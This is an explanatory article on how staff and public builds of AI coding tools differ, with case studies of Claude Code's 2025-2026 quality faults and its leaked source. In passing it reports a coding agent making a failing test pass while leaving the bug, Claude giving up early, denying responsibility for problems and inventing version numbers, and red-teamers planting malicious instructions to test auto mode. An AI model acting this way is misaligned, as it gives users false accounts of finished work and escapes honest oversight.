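# Staff builds and public builds of AI tools

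## How staff and the public come to use different versions

Companies that make AI tools also use them for their own work, often in a different version from the one customers get. The staff version may have newer features, a newer model, other instructions, wider permissions or different safeguards. Software companies worked this way for decades before language models arrived, mostly for good reasons. The difference matters for safety because companies treat their own experience with a product as evidence about it, and that experience comes from the staff version.

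Suppose an engineer at one of these companies and a customer both open the company's coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. Both type "fix the failing test". Their screens show the same product name and perhaps the same version number. The engineer's request goes to an unreleased model, and the agent can search the company's internal chat, where a colleague explained last week why the test broke. The customer's request goes to the current public model, which can read only the files in one folder and has instructions to keep its answers short. The engineer's agent fixes the bug, while the customer's makes a change that gets the test to pass but leaves the bug in place.

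The two people are imaginary, but differences like theirs are ordinary at the big AI companies. Every, a business publication, reported from inside OpenAI that many employees get models before the public does. They also have no limit on tokens, the chunks of text by which AI companies measure use, and their agents can access internal systems. One night OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, diagnosed a failed data export while the researcher who needed the data and the engineer on call slept, and had the data ready by morning. A customer's copy of Codex could not have done this, however good its model, because it cannot access OpenAI's export system.

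### The layers of a configuration

A build is one packaged copy of a program, compiled with certain features included or left out. How an AI tool behaves for a given person depends on factors including the build, the model, the system prompt (standing instructions that the product sends to the model before the user's words) and whatever the company's servers switch on or off. Together, these factors are called the configuration, which has at least seven layers. One layer is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps its history and sends it instructions.

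| Layer | How staff and customers can differ | Consequence for testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Staff may get a model before its release | Good results at work may belong to a model customers lack |
| Harness | Staff may run newer code | Staff may never run into a fault in the released code |
| System prompt | The wording may vary by user group or by model | A tester needs the customer's exact wording |
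| Default settings | Staff may have longer thinking time or no usage limits | A tester has to leave the defaults alone, as most customers do |
| Tools and permissions | Staff agents may reach internal systems | Staff use reveals little about an agent on a customer's machine |
| Server-side experiments | A server may turn a feature on for one group only | A test record needs the state of every flag as well as the version number |
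| Safeguards | One group may have looser filters on harmful use | A test without the filters measures the model rather than the product |

These layers tend to change together, which makes it hard to trace a difference to any one of them. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They said that each model now has its own system prompt, and that the prompt for the newest models is 80% shorter than the one the older models still get. So an employee who receives a new model early presumably receives a new system prompt too. If the tool then works better, nobody can tell whether the model or the prompt is responsible without changing them one at a time.

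Even the people who build a tool can lose track of who has which version. Willison asked whether Claude Code already ran on a rewritten version of Bun, the program that executes its code. Shihipar answered that it did internally. Willison later added a note that Anthropic had apparently been shipping the rewritten version to everyone since 17 June, before the conversation.

Most people never change default settings. Claude Code has an "effort" setting that controls how long the model thinks before it answers. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, most users stayed on the default level even after the company added notices to make the setting clearer. A test at another level would have measured a configuration that most customers did not use.

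Employees doing their jobs seldom attack their own tool, so ordinary use, even by thousands of them, would probably do little to test its safeguards against attacks. Claude Code's "auto mode" lets the agent proceed without a person approving each step. Wu told Willison that Anthropic evaluated the mode across all its internal users. The company also hired several outside testers to build environments with malicious inputs and planted instructions, and to check whether auto mode let any of them through.

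### Build-time and server-side flags

A feature flag is a switch that turns a feature on or off for chosen users. The company can set the flag either when it compiles the program or when the program runs.

If a build-time flag is off, the compiler leaves the feature out of the program. Fowler (2010), in *Feature Flag*, counted it as a small advantage that none of the new feature's code ends up in the released program. Hammant (2019) noted that such "build-flags" go back several decades. A company can compile the same source code once for staff and once for the public, and produce two different programs. Customers with the public build cannot turn on the missing feature with any setting, and the company cannot turn it on remotely, so it has to send out a new build.

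With a server-side flag, everyone receives the same package, which contains both the old behaviour and the new. When the program reaches the point where the two differ, it looks up on the company's server which one to use for this user. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) gives the example of a team replacing a core algorithm in a game. The team first turns the new algorithm on only for internal users, whom the software recognises by a special browser cookie. It then turns the algorithm on for a random 1% of all users, selected by user number. Nobody installs anything at either step, and the team can reverse the decision just as quickly.

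Two people using the same version of a tool can still have different features. They may be in different arms of an A/B test, in which a company gives different variants to two random groups and compares the results. One of them may be on a list of employees, or may have stopped the program from fetching flags. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code describe a setting that does this, which makes every flag fall back to its built-in default.

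The number of possible configurations also grows quickly with the number of flags. Ten independent on/off flags allow 2^10 = 1,024 combinations under a single version number, and twenty allow more than a million. Fowler thought that teams generally don't need to test them all. For flags that hide unfinished features, he recommended testing once with the flags the team expects to be on in the next release and once with all flags on. This is sound advice for catching clashes between features before a release, but it is less help to someone who later has to work out which combination a complaining customer had.

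### From employees to everyone

Dogfooding is a company's regular use of its own product, partly to find faults. The word spread from Microsoft, where in 1988 a manager, Paul Maritz, sent an email titled "Eating our own Dogfood" to Brian Valentine, the test manager for a networking product. Maritz challenged him to get more people inside the company to use the product.

Microsoft later made this routine. Computerwoche's *Microsoft CIO braves bugs, breaches as head beta-tester* describes a chief information officer who began rolling out software a year before its final release. He installed it directly on systems the company depended on, while corporate customers in Microsoft's early testing programme only had to install it on systems that did no real work. A later CIO, Tony Scott, told Stein that Microsoft's own IT department was the first customer for its business products and ran even alpha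 versions, the earliest and roughest, in production.

Facebook added stages between the employees and the public. *Development and Deployment at Facebook*, a 2013 paper by Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck, described the weekly release. On Sunday afternoon the new code entered the "latest" build, which employees used by default. On Tuesday afternoon it went to a set of internal servers that only Facebook's engineers could reach, then to a few thousand machines that served about 1% of users, and then to all servers. Facebook had roughly 1,000 development engineers at the time and no separate testing team, so employees did part of the testing when they ran into defects during the day. Feitelson and his colleagues saw this as an advantage because the number of testers grew as the company grew and its engineers wrote more changes.

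Chuck Rossi's *Rapid release at massive scale* describes how Facebook had changed its pace by 2017, releasing batches of tens to hundreds of changes every few hours, first to employees, then to 2% of production, then to everyone. Although Facebook's dogfooding is perhaps the best documented in the industry, its engineers watched the 2% stage especially for unusual cases that testing and employee use might have missed.

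In a staged rollout, developers release a change to a small group first and widen the release if nothing goes wrong. The small group is called the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* treats the method as a kind of experiment in which part of the service gets the change, the rest serves as the control, and engineers compare the two over the same period. A staged rollout also limits the damage from a faulty release. If a new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 1%. Google warns that a canary has to be large enough, run long enough and receive varied enough traffic to represent the whole service. A trial in quiet hours will probably miss faults that appear only under heavy load.

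Employees are rarely a representative sample of the public. Hodgson distinguishes a canary release, which goes to a random sample of users, from a release to internal users, whom the company picks. A random sample differs from the public only by chance. Employees of a software company know the product, have good hardware and can ask its author what a strange message means. Tests on employees also often lack a control group, since everyone in the office may have the new version at once.

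The other safeguard in a staged rollout is a soak period, a fixed wait during which a change stays with a small group before it goes further. Fortune (2017) described an automatic delay at Facebook that gave employees time to notice problems before new code reached the entire service. Under the weekly schedule of 2013, employees had the new code for about two days, from Sunday to Tuesday. Under the faster system of 2017, code went from employees to everyone in a few hours, so employees were much less likely to notice a fault that builds up over a day's use. Facebook accepted this partly because engineers could quickly switch off a faulty feature without replacing the code, using Gatekeeper, the company's tool for deciding which users see which features.

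AI companies have taken internal releases much further. Orosz (2025) reported in *How Claude Code is built* that the team of around a dozen engineers made some 60 to 100 internal releases and about one external release a day. Everyone at Anthropic used the internal version. At those rates, almost none of the packages that employees ran reached customers in the same form. The engineers got feedback within hours, as they wanted, but a package that an employee had used without noticing a problem was probably out of date within an hour.

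### Two purposes and one build

Companies want two things from staff use. They want to try out what is new, and they want to check what customers already have.

Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team gives new features to everyone at Anthropic, and to some early customers, before the public gets them. A feature then has to reach set thresholds for active users and retention before the company releases it. This is a sensible way to weed out features that nobody wants, but it can miss slow or hidden faults, because people may keep using a feature that has one. The process also means that employees work every day with features that most customers do not have yet, including some that will miss those thresholds and never ship.

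To check what customers have, by contrast, an employee needs the same build, prompt, settings and flags as customers, with everything experimental off. One copy of a program cannot do both at once. An employee who turns a new feature on can try it but will miss any fault that appears only with the feature off, while one who leaves it off sees what customers see but doesn't try the feature. Fowler's two combinations of flags reflect the same split, but an automated test suite can run through both quickly, whereas an employee with work to finish uses one configuration at a time.

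In 2008 Microsoft's chief information officer said that the company had tended not to go through the actual customer experience, because its staff always upgraded from a beta version and never from one finished release to the next. Facebook's 2013 arrangement came closer to letting staff test new code while sharing the public's experience. Its "latest" build was code that the public would get within about two days, and Gatekeeper could keep unfinished features switched off. A company can also divide its employees between the staff and public builds, though fewer people then use each one. Anthropic promised in April 2026 to put a larger share of its staff on the exact public build.

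Even with an identical configuration, employees would not be typical customers. Feitelson and his co-authors remarked that Facebook's staff used the site more intensively than most people did. The gap at OpenAI is much wider. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how much text different groups generated with Codex and with ChatGPT. In June 2026 Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output among OpenAI's workers, 63.3% among users with business accounts and 16.5% among individual users. The study describes OpenAI as an unusually favourable setting, with expert users, no limits on quantity and plenty of shared know-how, and says that use there is not representative of a typical organisation. Staff may well find the faults of heavy use sooner than anyone else, but they are badly placed to find the ones that trouble a beginner on a free plan.

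Three questions help in analysing a particular case. The first is which layer differed. This determines whether using the public build would have helped, because an employee can have the same package as customers and still be in a different server-side experiment. The second is what staff use caught and what it missed. This is harder to answer fairly because companies seldom write publicly about faults that employees stop before release, so the published record probably makes staff use look worse than it is. The third is whether an employee, an automated monitor or a customer noticed the problem first. If customers did, the time between their first complaints and the company's confirmation gives a rough idea of how much the difference harmed them.

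## The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026

In early March 2026, customers began to complain that Claude Code had become worse at programming. Anthropic investigated, but at first its engineers could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither their own use of the tool nor their tests reproduced the problem. On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem, an engineers' account of what went wrong, which traced the complaints to three changes. The company had reduced how long the model thought by default, introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and later told the model to keep its messages short.

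The faults were in the harness, the system prompt and the default settings. The model had not changed, and customers who connected their own programs to it directly through Anthropic's API saw no decline.

### Less thinking by default

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code ran the model at high effort by default. Some users found that it thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks, but it made waits much shorter and used up customers' allowances more slowly. On 4 March the company made medium the default and explained the decision in a notice inside the program. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the change, which it called the wrong tradeoff.

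Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, had defended the medium setting shortly before the reversal. He called it a sweet spot for most users and pointed out that anyone could choose a higher level. One developer replied that the change had gone unnoticed until the quality of the output collapsed, which had wasted perhaps a day's work.

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a difference between staff and public builds hid this fault. The company had measured the loss before the release but misjudged how much customers would mind it. Staff impressions may have played some part, because Cherny said that a chosen effort level carries over between sessions. An employee who had once picked high effort would have kept it when Anthropic lowered the default, and would have noticed no change. But this is a guess, because Anthropic has not published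 which levels its employees used.

The end date is also disputed. A developer who writes as arknill compared the postmortem with Claude Code's public changelog, which lists the changes in each version. By arknill's reading, the 7 April version restored high effort only for business plans and customers who paid by use, and individual Pro and Max subscribers did not get it back until 21 April. That would mean 48 days at medium effort for those subscribers instead of 34. arknill is openly hostile and makes mistakes, such as saying the Pro plan cost $100 or more a month when it cost $20, but the claim about dates rests on numbered releases that anyone can check.

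### Reasoning deleted on every turn

A language model working in Claude Code writes out its reasoning, uses a tool, reads the result and reasons again. It remembers the session only because the harness sends it the conversation so far with each request. If the harness leaves out the reasoning, the model still has a record of its file edits but not of the reasons for them.

Processing a long conversation from the beginning takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy in a cache until the conversation has been inactive for an hour. After that, the next message makes the server start over. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme example from Cherny, in which one message sent after a long break in a 900,000-token conversation could use up a significant part of a customer's allowance. Anthropic decided to shorten such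 conversations by removing the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but the code it released on 26 March removed it again on every later turn.

Suppose a developer spends the morning exploring a billing program with Claude Code and then goes to lunch for 70 minutes.

1. The developer comes back and asks the model to fix a wrong date on the invoices. The harness tells the server to keep only the latest block of reasoning, so most of the morning's reasoning disappears. Anthropic had intended this.
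2. The model traces the wrong date to a shared function. It reasons that the payroll program relies on the function's odd output, so it leaves the function alone and corrects the date inside the billing program.
3. The developer asks for a test. The harness should now be sending all the reasoning since lunch, but it repeats the instruction to keep only the latest block. That block is the one about payroll, so no harm is done yet.
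4. The model thinks about the test and writes it. The developer then asks it to tidy up the code. The latest block is now the one about the test, and the server throws away the one about payroll.
5. The model sees a date correction in what looks like the wrong place. It moves the correction into the shared function and breaks payroll.

The model might have avoided this mistake if it had mentioned payroll in its visible reply, since only the reasoning disappeared. This probably helps explain why customers' experiences differed so much. The model could also lose its reasoning sooner than in the example. If the developer typed a message while the model was using a tool, a new turn began, and the model lost even the reasoning behind the step it was carrying out.

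The bug also defeated the purpose of the change. Because the harness kept removing parts of the conversation, the server's cached copy no longer matched, and the server had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this caused the separate complaints about allowances running out too quickly. It fixed the bug on 10 April, after 15 days.

### Why staff did not see the bug

The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and dogfooding. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic blamed the delay partly on two unrelated experiments. One, switched on from the company's servers for staff only, changed how messages were queued. The other changed how Claude Code displays the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they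 tested the public build.

The queuing experiment is a clear example of a gap between staff and customers. An employee who installed the public package might still have been in the experiment, depending on whether the server identified employees by account or by build. Anthropic did not explain which it used.

The display change is harder to interpret. If it was active for customers too, it shielded many of them from the bug, and the complaints came from the rest. It may instead have been active mainly for employees, including those testing the public build. Either way, an engineer who downloaded the customers' version and used it normally would probably have seen nothing wrong.

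Anthropic also called the bug a corner case because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. That condition alone can't have done much to hide the bug from Anthropic's programmers, who presumably take lunch breaks and leave sessions open overnight, but it mattered in combination with the experiments. To see the bug, an employee had to be in a session that neither experiment interfered with, leave it idle for over an hour, and then send several more messages. The employee then had to suspect the harness, even though a language model can easily lose track of a conversation without a bug.

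Frequent internal releases may have made employees even less likely to notice the bug. It lasted only until the program closed, and the team was making dozens of internal releases a day in 2025. An employee who restarted often to get the newest release would have cleared the bug each time without knowing it was there.

A targeted test would have helped more here than more hours of staff use. An engineer could set the program's clock forward by an hour, send three messages, and check whether the third request still contained the reasoning that followed the first. The check takes seconds and does not depend on anyone noticing that the model seems forgetful. But somebody has to think of it, and dogfooding sometimes reveals faults that nobody thought to test for.

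### A limit on length

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Because the model tends to write at length, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks, and its usual evaluations had shown no decline.

While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did (a method called ablation). The length limits made both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 do 3% worse on one of these evaluations. Anthropic removed the line that set these limits on 20 April, four days after customers had received it.

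The 3% figure is often quoted without its context. arknill wrote that the line had degraded coding quality by 3%, but the drop appeared on only one of a larger set of evaluations. If engineers run enough evaluations, one of them will show a drop by chance. Chance is less likely here because two models showed the same drop, but 3% is still a poor estimate of what customers lost on their own work. Anthropic added that the line hurt quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so its effect may have depended on the rest of the prompt.

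As far as outsiders can tell, employees did not have a separate version without this line. If "internal testing" means that they worked with the new prompt, they had the fault for weeks, compared with four days for the public, and did not notice it. That would not be surprising. If the 3% means three percentage points, the line caused about one extra failure in 33 tasks, and people don't count a program's mistakes carefully enough to notice that.

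The difference that mattered was between models. Anthropic had written the line to curb Opus 4.7, but also sent it to people using Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

### How much the different builds explain

InfoQ's summary of the postmortem said that Anthropic's evaluations and dogfooding had missed all three problems "because internal staff were using different builds", and also because stale sessions were rare and the set of evaluations was narrow. Anthropic itself connected a difference between staff and public with only one of the three faults. It did promise to move more of its staff to the public build, which confirms that many of them had been using another one.

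| Change | Time before the fix | Documented gap between staff and public | What might have caught it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium effort by default | 34 days, or 48 for individual subscribers by arknill's count | None | A trial on some customers, with attention to hard tasks |
| Reasoning deleted on every turn | 15 days | A staff-only server experiment | A test that resumes an idle session and continues for several turns |
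| Limits on message length | 4 days | None | Broader evaluations with and without the line |

The build gap therefore explains part of why Anthropic missed one fault, the deletion bug. If every employee had switched to the public package in February, Anthropic would still have lowered the default effort, because it did so on purpose. It would also still have released the length limits, which had passed its tests. It might have found the deletion bug sooner, but only if the switch had also taken employees out of the queuing experiment, and the display change would still have made the bug harder to find.

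Differences between the two builds that Anthropic did not list may have contributed. Source code leaked from Claude Code about three weeks before the postmortem gives some idea of what they were. An employee with a newer model or no usage limit would have been slow to notice weaker reasoning or a draining allowance. This explanation is plausible for all three changes, but it is still conjecture.

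### How customers found the problem

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chipmaker AMD. In early April she posted an audit on GitHub, where Claude Code's users report faults. According to InfoQ, the audit covered 6,852 session files containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. She concluded that Claude Code had stopped studying code before changing it and had become unusable for complex engineering.

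Claw Times, drawing on a report in The Register, gave some of Laurenzo's figures. The average number of times the model read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. It also rewrote whole files more often when a small edit would have done. Her team used a stop hook, a script that runs when the model tries to finish, to detect when it was giving up early, asking for unnecessary permission or denying responsibility for a problem. The script caught no cases before 8 March, then about 10 a day until the end of the month.

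Cherny thanked her for the analysis but disputed part of it. Since February, Claude Code had by default left the model's reasoning out of both the screen display and the session files on the user's computer, so someone analyzing those files could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This is a serious objection to the audit's estimate that reasoning depth had fallen by about 67% by late February. It does not affect the counts of file reads and edits, which the session files include even when the reasoning is hidden.

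The timing limits what the audit can prove about the three changes. The drop that Laurenzo dated to late February came before any of them. Cherny suggested another possible cause, adaptive thinking, which Anthropic had introduced on 9 February and which lets the model decide how long to think. The stop-hook cases began four days after the cut in default effort and more than two weeks before the deletion bug, so they fit the effort change best. But the count also depends on when the team installed the hook and which phrases it looked for. Laurenzo showed convincingly that something had changed for her team, but her evidence for what had changed was weaker, because she had only one team doing one kind of demanding work and no group of users on the old settings to compare it with.

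The postmortem may have left out a cause. Another user sent Cherny the reference numbers of five bad sessions, and Cherny read the transcripts. All of the requests had used high effort, so the default setting had not caused the problem. On the turns where the model had made things up, such as a version number or a list of software packages, it had done no reasoning. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. One person who tried this reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent the reference numbers kept getting bad results. Adaptive thinking was not among the three causes that Anthropic published about two weeks later.

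Some outside measurements showed a much larger decline than Anthropic's 3%. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cited Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. The two figures are compatible because Kennedy's team combined defects, security problems and completion rates in its own work over a period when several changes overlapped, while Anthropic isolated the effect of one line of a prompt on one evaluation.

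Customers noticed the faults first, and Anthropic credited them, thanking those who had sent feedback from inside the tool or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. Customers were much less able to tell what was wrong. Two of the changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April and affected different parts of the traffic, so lost context for one person and shallow responses for another looked like a single general decline. The changelog would not have helped either. arknill searched its 3,285 lines and found no entry for the deletion bug or its repair, or for the introduction or removal of the length limits.

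### The promises and what followed

Besides moving more of its staff to the public build, Anthropic made several promises that addressed the faults more directly. It would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, with ablations to find out what each line did. Engineers would restrict instructions meant for one model to that model. Any change that might make the model less capable would have a soak period and a gradual rollout.

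The gradual rollout is probably the most valuable of these, because customers who don't yet have the change serve as a control group. In March Anthropic was trying to separate a real decline from ordinary variation in feedback, which such a comparison is designed to do. It would have worked whichever build staff were using.

Anthropic also promised to improve Code Review, its automated review tool. Engineers ran the tool on the change that had introduced the deletion bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug if it had access to the other code repositories involved, while Opus 4.6 missed it. This is encouraging, but the change was already known to be faulty, and Anthropic did not report how often the tool flags sound code. Opus 4.7 was not on sale when the bug went out in March.

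Critics thought the explanation was incomplete or late. Nolan reported that some customers felt "gaslit" because Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Others suspected that the company was short of computing power and had been rationing it. Anthropic replied that the faults had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full, but acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure. The two accounts are partly compatible, since both the effort change and the clearing of old reasoning were meant to save time and tokens, and a company with spare computing power would have had less reason to make them. This doesn't show that the bug was deliberate, and the extra work it created for the servers is evidence against that.

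LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, argued that developers need to be told about an incident while it is happening, and that an explanation several weeks later is no substitute. This seems fair. A customer who knew on 5 March that the default had changed could have changed it back in seconds, but the announcement in a dialog box evidently did not reach everyone. Customers could not have opted out of the deletion bug, but a public notice that Anthropic was investigating would have saved some of them from looking for the fault in their own work.

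InfoQ also relayed a Reddit user's report that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the limits of 25 and 100 words, and may have been other instructions that Anthropic never said it would remove. InfoQ treated the user's success with a workaround as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but this is weak evidence because the workaround countered five model behaviors at once.

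It is hard to tell whether Anthropic kept its promise about public builds, because the company gave no starting figure, target or deadline. A rise from 5% of staff to 10% would therefore count as keeping it. Staff were still getting new features first when Wu spoke to Willison in the summer of 2026, but a larger share of them might have been using the public build for much of their work. The promise also doesn't cover server-side experiments, such as the one on message queuing.

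A little more evidence about code review comes from InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), which reported in October that Claude now wrote roughly 90% of the tool's code and that nobody on the team kept a complete picture of it in their head. One proposed change had gone through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Anthropic has evidently put a lot of work into code review, as it said it would. It also depends on that review more than it used to, because an engineer who has never had the whole program in mind is less likely to notice that an idle session is behaving oddly.

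### The server faults of August and September 2025

Seven months earlier, Claude had similar problems that did not involve the build or the prompt. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults in Anthropic's servers and the software that runs on them. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so two people's experience can also differ because of the hardware that handles their requests, which neither of them can see.

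On 5 August 2025 some requests to the model Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations, which gave worse answers. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread the load between servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share was much lower for customers who used the model through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

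The percentage of requests affected can make a fault like this seem smaller than it was. In its first notice, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said the fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. But McAllister reported that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who made 50 requests in a day would have about a one in three chance of being affected at least once. The requests were not independent, because the routing was "sticky": once one message went to the wrong server, later ones in that conversation usually did too. The fault was therefore concentrated on fewer people, and it affected them much more than the average suggests.

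Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. A wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third fault affected how the servers chose the next token. A model gives every possible token a probability, and the server picks from the most likely ones. To save time, Anthropic's TPU servers used an approximate method to find these. Under certain conditions, the method returned the wrong tokens and could leave out the most likely one.

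A workaround for a related problem had hidden this last fault since December 2024. In August, engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, and this exposed the deeper bug. The bug was still intermittent, depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. As with the display change in 2026, a separate piece of code had hidden a fault from the people best placed to fix it.

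The company's evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An evaluation that checks only whether the finished program works will pass a model that wrote a stray character and then corrected it, though a customer watching the screen will have seen the mistake. McAllister also acknowledged that the evaluations were not sensitive enough, and promised to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reprinted a comment in which the programmer Mike Hearn objected that the company was relying still more on evaluations when it seemed to lack ordinary unit tests for the faulty code. His objection was reasonable, since a unit test can check directly that the most likely token is still on the list. The new monitoring may still have helped Anthropic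 confirm at once in 2026 that its servers were not the cause.

An employee using the exact public build would have met the 2025 faults only if their request happened to go to an affected server. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* noted that the volume of customer complaints had again led the engineers to the cause. The complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine load-balancing change.

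Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. They restrict when engineers may look at customers' conversations, particularly those that customers have not sent in as feedback. Willison (2025) highlighted the company's explanation that engineers could not examine the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. The rules are worth having, and they make staff use more valuable because an employee can show a colleague a session that went wrong. When a fault does not affect staff, engineers have to wait for a customer to send them a session, as Cherny did in April 2026 before he could read those five transcripts.

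## Staff-only features in Claude Code's leaked source

Three weeks before Anthropic published its postmortem, a packaging mistake let outsiders see how the staff build of Claude Code differed from the public one. Version 2.1.88, released at the end of March 2026, included a source map. Companies compress JavaScript programs before releasing them, and a source map lets engineers trace an error in the compressed program back to the original line of code. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) reported that Chaofan Shou, an intern at Solayer Labs, announced the leak on 31 March, and that within hours thousands of developers were analysing about 512,000 lines of code.

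Anthropic confirmed that the release contained some internal source code, blamed human error in packaging, and said that the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* quotes a security researcher who thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* cites a company spokesperson as saying that the code had dozens of flags for features that looked finished but had not shipped. Anthropic's statements did not address the instructions that only employees received, so the account of them below relies on outsiders who read the code.

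### How the compiler removes staff code

*How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* describes a variable called USER_TYPE. Anthropic sets it to "ant" (presumably short for Anthropic) when it compiles a staff build and to "external" when it compiles the public one. Many passages in the code apply only if the value is "ant".

When Anthropic compiles the public build, the compiler replaces the variable with the fixed value "external". Because "external" can never equal "ant", if one of these passages adds a paragraph to the system prompt, the compiler deletes that paragraph, along with any code that only that passage used.

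Customers received a program without the staff features, but the source map shipped with it still contained the code for them. Kuberwastaken (2026) explains in *Claude Code's Entire Source Code Got Leaked via a Sourcemap in npm* that source maps hold the full text of the original files, including comments and any code the compiler later removes.

The check identifies the build, not the user, so an employee who installs the public package loses the staff-only instructions. Server-side flags seem to depend on the user's account instead. *Claude Code's Secret Features*, from the same website as the description of USER_TYPE, reports that many of them stay off for accounts outside Anthropic. If that is right, employees could have stayed in an experiment like the one on message queuing even while using the public build.

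### Counts that disagree

Several analysts tried to measure how much code the public never gets, including the software company Ralabs in *What Anthropic accidentally taught us about building with AI* and the newsletter Engineer's Codex in *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*.

| What they counted | Figures | Why they may differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source files | Roughly 1,900 in Nolan, 2,203 in Ralabs | Unclear |
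| Lines of code | About 512,000 in VentureBeat, 600,000 in Engineer's Codex | Probably rounding |
| Employee checks | At least 291, in 143 files, in *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* | Only one count |
| Build-time flags | 89 in *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight*, 44 in Engineer's Codex | The lower count may cover only unreleased features |
| Server-side flags | More than 500 in *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* | Only one count |
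| Hidden or unreleased features | More than 24 in *Claude Code's Secret Features*, more than 20 in Engineer's Codex | No shared definition of a feature |

These figures show that there were many differences, but not how large they were, because a single check may guard anything from one line of logging to an entire assistant. *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight* also estimates that 30 to 40% of the functionality is missing from the public build, but does not explain how to measure that share.

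Some of the analysts were careless, too. *Claude Code's Secret Features* lists controls for company-managed devices as staff-only, while its sister page describes business customers using them. Kuberwastaken names 18 species of a virtual pet hidden in the code, none of them an octopus, but *Claude Code Source Leak*, a post from Dustin's AI Lab, reports getting an octopus when Anthropic released the pet on 1 April. The pet's species is a minor detail, but the discrepancy is a reason to want a second source for more important claims.

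### Tools, features and instructions

The staff-only tools seem to be few. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the leaked code with the source of ten other coding agents, counts 43 tools in it. Kuberwastaken marks three tools as internal: one changes settings, one suggests code changes in the background, and the third is called Tungsten and has no useful description. Engineer's Codex adds a feature that let employees keep documentation current. They put a special header on a file, and a second agent, which could edit only that file, updated it when the staff build was idle.

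The unreleased features were more ambitious. KAIROS is a version of Claude Code that runs all the time and periodically decides whether there is anything worth doing. According to Kuberwastaken, it postpones any action that would hold up the user for more than 15 seconds. A related process called autoDream tidies the agent's saved notes while the user is away. Engineer's Codex calls KAIROS fully built, but *Inside Claude Code*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, interprets the flags as a sign of work in progress. Employees may not have had KAIROS at all, because a build-time flag is separate from the employee check and Anthropic could have left it off in both the staff and public builds.

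The differences in the system prompt probably affected employees' daily work more. Ralabs reports that the public prompt instructed the model to go straight to the point and be extra concise, while the staff prompt gave fuller writing advice, such as to put the main point first and make messages clear to someone returning after a break. Other developers who read the file found that the staff version also instructed the model to point out mistaken assumptions in requests, mention bugs near the one it was fixing, and run the tests before calling a task finished.

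They also described a separate verification agent, which tries to break a substantial piece of work before the main agent can declare it done. They reported that only staff had this agent, but Ralabs read the same file carefully and describes the agent as an ordinary part of Claude Code.

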